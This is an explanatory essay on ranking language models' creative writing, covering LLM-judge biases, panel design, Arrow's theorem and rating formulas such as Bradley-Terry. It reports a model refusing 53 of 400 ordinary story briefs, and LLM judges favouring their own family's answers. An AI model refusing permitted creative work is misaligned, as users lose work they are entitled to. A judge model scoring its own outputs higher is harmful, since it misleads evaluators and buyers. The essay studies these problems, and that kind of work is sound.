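The story lost on only two criteria, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload." So the judge detected the overwriting, but its high marks on the other criteria far outweighed this. It gave the story four plus signs for following instructions, although the story continues until years after college, and three for coherence, although Surge's writer compared the final paragraph to gibberish.

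The judge also preferred the version of the angry mother's text message that read like an FAQ page. That version promised her partner plenty of time with the kids, although the brief says she is leaving them with him. The judge praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure," which suit an essay better than an angry text. The judge noted that the response was less realistic but scored it higher for being interesting.

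Hand-picked examples can't show how often such mistakes happen, but these show one way a long list of criteria can fail. If a judge gives an overwritten text inflated scores on seven criteria at once, two criteria designed to catch overwriting won't change the result.

### Separate criteria or one impression

Feuer and colleagues tested whether judges treat criteria separately, using the 500 requests in ArenaHard. Their judges compared each response with one from a fixed reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers turned the answers into numbers from 1 to 5 and looked for the weights that best predicted the verdict:

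overall verdict = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + *b*₃ × safety + *b*₄ × conciseness + *b*₅ × style + error

The unexplained share is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the verdicts. It is 0% if the five marks fully determine the verdict and 100% if they are no help in predicting it. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that includes squares of the marks and products of pairs of marks, but it explained only two to four percentage points more. The table uses this version.

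| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Feuer and colleagues take these figures as evidence that judges don't follow their rubrics. That is hard to dispute for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without reasoning, about 15% of its marks were missing and became ties, but that is probably too few to produce an unexplained share near 90%.

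GPT-4o mini's 26% is less damning. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the task, so correctness might count most in a medical answer and style in a poem. The formula uses the same weights for every task, so it would fail to explain some verdicts even from a judge that did this well.

Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93 across the four judges, so you could nearly predict the ranking on correctness or safety from the ranking on style. A halo effect would produce this pattern.

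Good responses can also be good in several ways at once, which was likely here because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that does badly at almost everything, to GPT-4. Even a perfect judge would find high correlations between the criteria across such unequal models. The judges' prompt also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

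These were general chat requests and the judges are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a current judge would mark a short story. Lech Mazur's benchmark provides evidence on fiction. Before it switched to pairwise comparison, it had LLM judges score each story from 0 to 10. Epoch AI describes the August 2025 version, in which seven judges answered 16 questions about each story of roughly 400 to 500 words. Some questions covered craft, such as plot, character and originality, and others covered how well the story used its ten required elements.

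In Mazur's data, the scores for craft and for the required elements have a correlation of 0.836, so they share about 70% of their variance. Some of this overlap is surely real, because the judges had to assess whether each element was an organic part of the story, and a writer who can build a plot around a lighthouse keeper and a broken compass is also likely to score well on plot. A halo effect would raise the correlation further, because a judge that rates the prose highly might also give a high score to a compass that appears once and doesn't affect the plot.

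The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a tester could by editing the stories. For example, they could take a well-written story and reduce the compass to a passing mention without changing anything else. A judge that assesses each criterion independently would lower the mark for the compass but not the mark for character. In the reverse test, the tester would keep all ten elements but make the prose duller.

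When Feuer and colleagues had the criteria marked one at a time, the scores changed a great deal but the order of the models stayed largely the same. A ranking may therefore stay much the same even when a halo effect makes the scores for separate criteria unreliable. That unreliability matters more to a buyer who wants to know which model is best at dialogue than to one who only reads the overall list.

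### Taking one judge away

Mazur also recalculated the older ranking with individual judges left out. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max rose from 12th place to 9th and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 7th to 10th. The top group stayed where it was.

Neither of the models that moved is a Claude model, so Claude favoring its own family can't directly explain the change. Claude seems to have scored Gemini's stories higher than the other judges did, and Qwen's lower. A small difference in scores would be enough to change the ranking. Suppose seven judges give a model an average of 8.3, and one of them gave it 8.6. Leaving that judge out lowers the average by only 0.05, but that can drop the model several places in the middle of the list, where scores are close together.

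The top group's stability is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one judge's preferences. But removing one judge from a panel is a mild test, because the remaining judges still determine most of the result. Having each judge produce a ranking alone is a harder test. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the ArenaHard requests and judge one another's answers in pairs, then calculated a separate set of ratings from each judge's verdicts. The standard deviation of a model's ratings across the ten judges ranged from about 100 points for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus to 342 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this spread is noise from the rating method, which updates ratings after every comparison, but the judges clearly disagreed about Gemini 2.0 Flash in particular.

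Mazur's current pairwise ranking accounts for some of this uncertainty. Its margins of error come from repeatedly redrawing both the stories and the judges at random and recalculating the ratings. The clear gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the April 2026 list is therefore unlikely to come from one eccentric judge. But the redrawn panels still contain only Mazur's own judges, so the margins can't show how a panel of novelists would have judged the stories.

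### Judging one's own writing

A judge that favors its own writing could raise its maker's models in a ranking. This *self-preference* is hard to measure because a strong model should often prefer its own work. For example, GPT-4o is judging correctly when it picks its own summary over a worse one.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two. Nine models answered 596 requests for information or summaries. Three trained annotators scored every answer on six qualities, and the nine models scored the same answers as judges. The researchers then fitted this formula:

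judge's score = judge's usual leniency + *b* × human score + self-preference + family preference + noise

The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. In one of the paper's illustrations, *b* is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If people score the judge's own answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

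GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and each favored older models from its own family. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference, so choosing one of them as the judge could decide which came first.

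There is some doubt about whether such results reflect favoritism at all. A model that can't solve a problem will often be unable to recognize the right answer either, and its vote becomes close to a guess. Half of those guesses would go to its own wrong answer, which looks like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this in two steps. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the judge chose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one by another model that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured how often the judge chose that. Only the difference counts:

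self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice exam | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

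Almost all of Llama's apparent favoritism came from guessing. GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's worse summary than its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier methods found, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The remaining effect may matter more for writing than this average suggests. The correction removed nearly 99% of the effect in mathematics but about 79% in open-ended requests, where style plays a larger part. None of the tasks was fiction, and most of the judge models are from 2024 or earlier. For open-ended requests, a panel of three other LLMs decided which answer was worse, so the result depends partly on their preferences.

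Yang, Hu and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 20 models' responses to 100 questions from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often a judge picked its own response from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that contained none of its own writing. Several models that were good at recognizing quality still strongly favored their own responses, and stronger models were often no fairer than weaker ones. Roytburg and colleagues also found that larger models tended to retain more self-preference after correction.

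This method works only if the pairs it treats as equal really are equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.658, although the two scores were within half a point of each other 72% of the time. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the responses into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method in about 80% of cases, which is respectable for pairs chosen to be difficult. But if Claude writes a better response, GPT-5 and Gemini fail to recognize that it is better, and Claude then votes for it, the method counts that vote as bias.

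Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when judges compared responses on one quality at a time before reaching a verdict. Self-preference may partly be a halo effect, in which a familiar style raises the judge's opinion of a response's other qualities.

### Order and length

Some judges favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a judge would choose A 55% of the time if order had no effect, but the first position adds 10 percentage points. A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. A tester who always puts A first gets the wrong figure, while one who uses both orders gets the right average:

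(65% + 45%) / 2 = 55%

Fein and colleagues ran every pair in both orders so that neither text gained an unfair advantage from its position. The order can still influence the judge, though. If the judge picks the first text in both runs, each story gets one vote, and we learn nothing about either story.

Length is harder to correct for because longer texts are sometimes better. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, LLM judges gave higher scores to longer texts. The association effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human scores, so the judges scored longer texts higher by about as much as the annotators did. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the annotators were right. The texts were summaries and answers to questions, and the researchers left out highly subjective requests such as "Tell me a joke," so the result may not apply to stories.

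Training data can give a model a much stronger preference for long stories than the voters who produced the data had. Reddit's voters had only a moderate preference for longer stories, but when Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on their votes without balancing the stories' lengths, it picked the longer story in most cases. Its agreement with voters stopped improving at about 70%.

### What a panel can fix

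Evaluators usually combine several judges to offset the quirks of any one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their ten judges erred in different directions. Zhipu's GLM-4-Flash won 18% of its contests on average but 34% when it was the judge. GPT-4o won 42% on average but only 26% when it was the judge. The paper reports these results as 90% too high and 38% too low, but both gaps are 16 percentage points, so they would cancel out in an average.

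The method goes further than averaging. A small program adjusts how much each comparison changes the ratings, and it is trained to bring every judge closer to the panel's consensus, so less disagreement among the judges is expected. A more convincing result is that, on 100 new requests with human ratings, the judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.65 to 0.81, even though the program had never used human ratings.

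However, a panel can still favor companies whose models are on it. If seven judges each add 0.35 points to their own family's stories, every family with one judge on the panel gains 0.05 points on average, and a family with no judge gains nothing. Excluding judges from contests that involve their own family solves this, but when stories are marked out of ten, it also means that different models face different panels. A model then gets an advantage if the judge excluded from grading it is the strictest.

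The larger problem is bias that the judges share:

panel's average = quality + shared bias + average of individual errors

If each judge's individual error is typically about 0.7 points and the errors are independent, averaging seven judges reduces the error to 0.7 / √7, or about 0.26. Adding judges does not reduce any bias the judges share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges favor wordy answers, the consensus will too, and that their method could reinforce the preference.

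Language-model judges probably made many of the same mistakes on the English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench. The average judge agreed with the annotators on only 32% of the pairs, so a majority vote of all 14 judges would probably have done no better, and perhaps worse. A tester who checked only how well the judges agreed with one another would have taken their agreement as a good sign.

Only readers from outside the panel can reveal such a bias, and they need to grade only a sample. If people read 400 randomly chosen pairs from a ranking, their rate of agreement with the panel would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with people 73% of the time from one that agrees 54% of the time. The sample should include many pairs from the top of the list, because a panel that easily spots the weakest models can still be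 wrong about which of the best two writes better.

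## How separate scores are combined into one order

Even if graders made no mistakes, the tester would still have several marks for each model, and a single ranking needs one mark per model. Here are invented marks out of ten for three models.

| | Prose | Accuracy | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

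With equal weights, all three tie. A tester who wants a winner might give one criterion a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. If that criterion is prose, A scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.2. The table shows the results for each choice of criterion.

| Criterion with the weight of 0.4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Instructions | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

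Every choice puts a different model first, and few testers could explain why accuracy deserves 0.4 and not 0.3.

The tester could try to avoid weights by counting how many criteria each model wins. A beats B on prose and instructions, B beats C on prose and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and instructions. Each model beats one rival by two criteria to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so no order agrees with all three results. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

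### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of counting won't fully solve this. Suppose two or more criteria each put at least three models in order, and the tester wants a rule that merges those orders into one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of separate orders.
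- It always produces an order, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every criterion puts one model above another, the final order does too.
- No single criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B, and not on where it puts any other model.

Counting criteria fails only because it can produce cycles. Ranking by prose alone never produces cycles, but it ignores accuracy and instructions. Averaging each model's places avoids both problems but breaks the last condition. A, B and C each come first, second and third once, so their averages tie. If model D is added, with 3 for prose, 8 for accuracy and 3 for instructions, it comes second on accuracy and pushes C down to third and A to fourth. B is then alone in first place, with an average place of 2 against 2.33 for A and C, although the marks of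 A, B and C haven't changed.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in published results for MMLU, an exam for language models in 57 subjects. It compares models on accuracy, speed and output length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. On world history, the paper ranks 15 models by their average place. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. The paper reports cycles in 51 subjects and such reversals in 44.

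Those counts make the problem look more common than it is, because a subject is counted if even one cycle appears anywhere among the models. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 83 selected sets of models. Cycles never appeared when all three measures were versions of accuracy, but they appeared in about 19% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Arrow's theorem is therefore of little practical concern to a tester whose criteria mostly agree. None of these measures concerns prose, so the percentages don't carry over to writing, but vividness and economy could easily conflict, as accuracy and speed do.

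Arrow wanted a rule that would work whatever people preferred. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying his theorem to criteria. She argued that a criterion, unlike a person, always ranks the same options the same way, so a rule for weighing criteria need not handle every possible combination of orders. Her objection is fair for a single comparison of three finished texts. But a leaderboard's rule has to handle models that don't exist yet, so its designer can't know which combinations will turn up.

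The more important limit is that Arrow's theorem is about orders, and graders often give marks. An average uses the size of each difference between marks, and how A's average compares with B's depends only on their own marks, so adding D doesn't affect it. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that orders alone contain too little information for a satisfactory social choice.

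But marks help only if they are comparable. Suppose the person checking accuracy is cautious and gives A, B and C marks of 6, 8 and 7 instead of 5, 9 and 7. The order on accuracy is the same, but the averages are now 7.33 for A, 6.67 for B and 7 for C. The narrower range halves the influence of accuracy, even though the weights are unchanged. Sen showed that numerical scores don't avoid the impossibility result unless they are also comparable, so the tester here has to say how many points of prose make up for a lost point of accuracy.

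Medians seem to require fewer assumptions, because they use only the order of the grades. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method from this idea. The median can't rank the three models here, because all three have a median of 7. Using it also assumes that every grader means the same thing by "good". Without that assumption, a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

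Arrow's theorem allows a single ranking of writing, as long as the method uses more than the separate orders or doesn't have to satisfy every condition for all possible results. A tester can avoid the theorem by averaging marks, but must then justify how much charm makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

### Making weak spots count for more

An ordinary average lets a high mark make up completely for an equally large shortfall elsewhere. When Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark still used marks out of ten, it combined them with a power mean, which makes low marks count for more. With an exponent of 0.5, the software takes the square root of each mark, averages the roots and squares the result:

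score = (*w*₁ × √*x*₁ + *w*₂ × √*x*₂ + …)²

The *x*s are the marks and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, A's marks of 9, 5 and 7 have square roots of 3, 2.236 and 2.646. These average 2.627, and squaring that gives a score of about 6.90. B and C get the same score because they have the same three marks in a different order. A steadier model with three 7s scores 7 and ranks above all three.

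The penalty is mild unless a mark is very low. Marks of 10, 10 and 1 also average 7, but their power mean is 5.96. That penalty seems about right for a short story, where a dull middle does some harm and an incomprehensible ending does a lot. It is far too small for a council summary that gives the wrong cost.

Mazur gave 60% of the weight to the questions about craft and 40% to those about the ten required elements. A story that gets 9 on every craft question and 5 on every element therefore ranks above one that gets 5 on craft and 9 on the elements.

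| | Ordinary average | Power mean |
|---|---|---|
| Craft 9, elements 5 | 7.40 | 7.26 |
| Craft 5, elements 9 | 6.60 | 6.46 |

The exponent lowers each story's score by 0.14 points, while the 60/40 split creates a 0.8-point gap between them. With equal weights, the stories would have tied under either formula. The exponent can change the order of two models with nearly equal averages, but the choice of weights deserves more debate.

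### Turning wins into ratings

Votes between pairs of texts give the tester no marks to combine. The obvious substitute, each model's share of wins, favors models that met weak opponents, as Singh and colleagues point out. Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after each contest and so depends on the order in which the votes arrive. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. On the usual chess scale, its formula is:

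chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

On Arena's creative-writing list of November 22, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Argon by 1,525 points to 1,521. The formula turns that lead into a probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(−4/400)) ≈ 0.506

If the two models met 1,000 times with no ties, Fable would be expected to win about 506 contests and lose 494. It would take around 29,000 direct contests just to reduce the margin of error to the size of that lead. The average model on the list has taken part in about 7,100 contests in total. Indirect results help, but a 4-point lead is still very weak evidence that one model is the better writer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that the top of such a list can also depend on a few votes.

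Mazur's current ratings use a variant of an older idea. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the appeal of each option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around its usual level. The reader picks whichever text appeals more at the time. In this version, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = Φ((A's strength − B's strength) / (σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))))

In Thurstone's formula, Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, σ is the typical amount by which a model's performance varies, and ρ is how closely the two models' performances rise and fall together. If ρ is the same for every pair, the formula's predictions are very similar to those of Bradley-Terry.

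*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the same gap in ratings doesn't mean the same odds of winning for every pair of models. Two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive contests against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. A company that uses the ratings to compare its new model with its old one will therefore tend to underestimate the difference. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

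The choice of formula had more effect on Mazur's list of April 2026. Mazur ranks models with a version of Thurstone's method that uses the size of each win, and also publishes Bradley-Terry ratings for reference. Under Bradley-Terry, Claude Opus 4.7 would move from third to second and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would overtake GPT-5.2 for fifth. ERNIE 5.0 and Grok 4.1 Fast would fall from 17th and 18th to joint last, both with a rating of −14.98. A rating like that usually means that a model has no recorded wins, in which case its Bradley-Terry rating would keep falling until the software stopped the calculation. Margins let the judges distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 15th with either method, so the formula can't explain its low place.

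Neither formula can represent a cycle, because each gives a model one rating. Suppose A beats B in two thirds of their contests, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. This can happen when a third of the voters care only about prose, a third only about accuracy and a third only about following instructions. Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same rating, and so gives each a 50% chance of beating either of the others, however many votes are collected.

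It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked for sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley-Terry kept it in 77% of cases in one setting and 57% in another, which was still better than Elo. Some of the failures may come from pairs with only a few votes, where the majority was due to chance.

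### Who else is on the list

A rating can also change because someone adds a model. With the same three groups of voters, a near-copy of C would tie with C and, like C, usually beat A and lose to B. Adding it therefore lowers A's overall win rate and raises B's. If every pair meets equally often, the win rates become 56% for B, 50% for both versions of C and 44% for A. B now ranks first and A ranks last, although A still beats B two times in three.

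*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that copies can help their owner even when voters have no such differences in taste and Bradley-Terry describes them perfectly. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies substantially raised some models' ranks.

The operator of a leaderboard affects the ratings by choosing which models to include. Under its policy, updated in April, Arena may retire a model when a newer one from the same series appears, or when several companies offer models that are cheaper and better overall (Arena, 2026). It publishes a list of retired models. These rules make sensible use of votes, but they mean a new model is compared with a different set of models than its predecessor was.

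Mazur accepted this dependence to make each comparison fairer. Both stories answer the same brief, so neither model benefits from an easier one. Strong models' scores out of ten also cluster near the maximum, but a judge that would give two stories 8.6 can still pick one over the other when comparing them directly.

The change created a problem for Epoch AI, which had been copying the scores into an index of models' general capabilities. The index needs scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Mazur's new ratings center on zero for whichever models are in the pool, so adding several weak models would raise everyone else's rating. Epoch AI stopped updating its copy after the list of August 8, 2025, which has 50 models. Mazur published more scores out of ten after that date, including some from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, so Epoch AI's copy of the old series is incomplete.

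Epoch AI's decision was right for an index that compares models across years. But marks out of ten are comparable over time only if the judges' standards stay the same. If a new judge is stricter, an 8 may reflect better writing than an 8 did the year before, even though the scale looks the same.

### Refused briefs

The tester also has to decide what to do when a model writes nothing for a brief. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of Mazur's 400 briefs. Mazur left those unscored and put a warning beside the model's name. Based on the 347 stories it wrote, the model ranked third, with an estimated 86.5% chance of beating a typical opponent.

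If each refusal had counted as a loss, that figure would have been about 75%:

0.865 × 347 / 400 ≈ 0.75

That would have put it sixth, behind Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as the two GPT-5.4 entries. The estimate assumes that the refusals fell evenly across its opponents and that those opponents refused nothing.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how good the finished stories are, but a publisher that needs 400 stories would rather see refusals counted. Pax Historia, an online history game with its own model leaderboard, also leaves out failed responses. The company warns on its page that a model that crashes half the time could still rank well, and says it tracks reliability separately. Leaving out refusals could also raise a model's score if the briefs it refuses are ones it would have handled badly.

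### The case for one ranking

The most practical argument for a single ranking is that buyers need a summary. Someone who wants help writing letters won't study 20 scores for each of 425 models, and without a ranking will probably choose by brand or price. A rough ranking can be a better guide than either, even if the scores are weighted arbitrarily.

The further a buyer's needs are from the list's weights, the more the buyer loses by following the list. Suppose the list gives prose a weight of 0.4, so A comes first. A buyer who would have given that weight to accuracy gets a model that scores 6.8, slightly worse than B's 7.2. A buyer who cares only about accuracy gets a model that scores 5 when one that scores 9 was available. The ranking works for buyers with balanced needs but fails those with a specific job in mind, who often spend the most.

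Supporters can also argue that the weights rarely matter because models that do well on one quality tend to do well on the others. Decent evidence supports this where answers can be checked. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) had a small LLM judge choose the better of two answers on five question-and-answer benchmarks without seeing the correct answer. Bradley-Terry ratings based on its choices put the models in nearly the same order as their true accuracy, with 6% to 9% of pairs reversed on four benchmarks and 20% on the fifth. Differences in style and the judge's preference for models from its own family had little effect on the order.

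That result is a success for pairwise ranking, and it answers the complaint that such votes measure only polish. However, the judge only had to decide which answer was more likely to be correct, and stories have no answer key to check a ranking against. The researchers also left out models whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, which are the hardest to put in order.

Correlations between criteria can also mislead because they depend on which models are included. Across A, B and C, the correlation between any two criteria is −0.5, so a model that scores well on one tends to score badly on another. Adding three weak models that score 3, 2 and 1 on everything raises the correlation to 0.75. A tester who saw only that figure might conclude that the criteria measure the same thing and that the weights don't matter. But A, B and C, the models a buyer would consider, still tie,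 and their order still changes whenever the weights do. With LLM judges, part of the correlation may also come from the halo effect.

The strongest argument for a single ranking is that it can identify weak models. A model that scores 3 on everything finishes below A, B and C however the scores are weighted, and the published lists largely agree about which models are weak. Someone who uses a ranking only to rule out the bottom half will seldom make a mistake.

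LLM judges can also usually separate strong models from weak ones. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight LLM judges compare responses by 55 models from Arena. The judges often disagreed with people about individual comparisons, but their overall rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98. Their ratings were off by an average of 27 to 63 points, depending on the judge. A better method of using the judges' scores reduced the error to about 18 points. That is still too large to confirm a 4-point lead, or most of the gaps within the 43 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena's creative-writing list.

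Kargi and Salinas also cite an ArenaHard result in which Gemini 2.5 fell from second place to eighth, and its win rate from 79% to 49%, when the judge was changed. The published margins of error were about 2 points, but they accounted only for sampling variation, not for the choice of judge. Feuer and colleagues found that converting judgments into ratings can make them look more certain than they are.

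### Other ways to report the results

The simplest alternative is to print the table of marks without the average. A *profile* like this shows both A's 9 for prose and its 5 for accuracy, so a town council can see at once why A is a risky choice. But the council then has to weigh the marks itself, which most readers aren't used to doing. Profiles also need more data, because dividing the same number of briefs among four kinds of writing doubles the margin of error on each score. And a halo effect can make a profile look more informative than it is.

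Tiers keep the list short by grouping models that are too close to separate. On Arena's creative-writing list, the top four models are within 7 points of one another, and the fifth is 14 points behind the fourth. That gap looks like a natural place to end the first tier, but the formula gives the fourth model only a 52% chance of beating the fifth. From fifth to fifteenth place, neighboring models are never more than 6 points apart, so wherever the tester draws the next line, it will separate two models with nearly identical scores.

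Evaluators can instead rank models for a particular task and reader. For council summaries in which accuracy counts double, B scores 7.5, C scores 7 and A scores 6.5. This order is easy to defend because anyone who disagrees can point to the weight they would change. But this approach replaces one list with dozens, each based on fewer votes. If Arena divided its 1.5 million creative-writing votes evenly among ten tasks, the margins of error would be about three times as wide. Evaluators also have to decide what councilors want, preferably by asking some of them.

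The most cautious approach is a partial order, which puts one model above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No choice of weights can reverse such a verdict. A, B and C stay unranked. Model D, with its 3 for prose, 8 for accuracy and 3 for instructions, goes below B but not below A or C, because it is more accurate than both. Many readers would find that absurd. The method also gives fewer answers as the criteria multiply. If two models are equally likely to win on each of *k* separate criteria, the chance that one of them wins on all of them is:

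2 × (1/2)^*k*

Suppose one model ranks above another only if it scores higher on every criterion. If two models are equally likely to lead on each criterion, independently of the others, the chance that either one leads on all of them is 25% with three criteria and 0.2% with ten. Measurement error leaves even more pairs unranked, because a model that is worse on every criterion can still score a tenth of a point higher on one by luck.

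Partial orders work better with two criteria, and Arena already publishes one for score and cost. Its chart marks the models that no other model beats on both. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't marked because Gemini 4 Argon scores 3 points higher and costs 3 cents per task instead of 8. Claude Fable 5.2 is marked because no model scores higher, though it costs eight times as much as Argon for 4 more points. Buyers can decide whether the higher score is worth the extra cost. The chart omits 313 of the 425 models because their cost data is missing.

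Gordienko and colleagues propose a compromise for cases in which the criteria conflict. The tester compares models in pairs, counting the one that is better on most criteria as the winner, and publishes the full order if there is one. If not, the tester looks for a model that beats all the others, and failing that, for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 machine-learning datasets, this gave a full order for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. With A, B, C and a model that is weak on everything, the shortlist would be A, B and C. That reflects the conflict accurately but doesn't help much in choosing among the three, and the method still weights all criteria equally.

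Finally, a tester can keep the single list and publish how easily it changes. The tester can try every possible set of weights and report how often each model comes first. A, B and C would each come first with a third of the weightings, so a reader would know to ignore their order. A fourth model that scored 8 on everything would come first with 62.5% of all weightings, losing only to specialists when one criterion counts for much more than another. The tester can also report the order for each grader separately and for repeated samples of the briefs. Gordienko and colleagues resampled exam questions and found that, on average, the same model came first in 87% of samples, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76%.

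Recalculating the ranking with different weights takes little extra work if the tester has kept the separate marks, but it is impossible if voters only picked a winner. Adding new graders costs money. The tester also has to choose which weights to try, and this choice affects how stable the ranking looks. Almost any ranking will look fragile if the range includes giving all the weight to instructions, and solid if the range is only 0.32 to 0.35.
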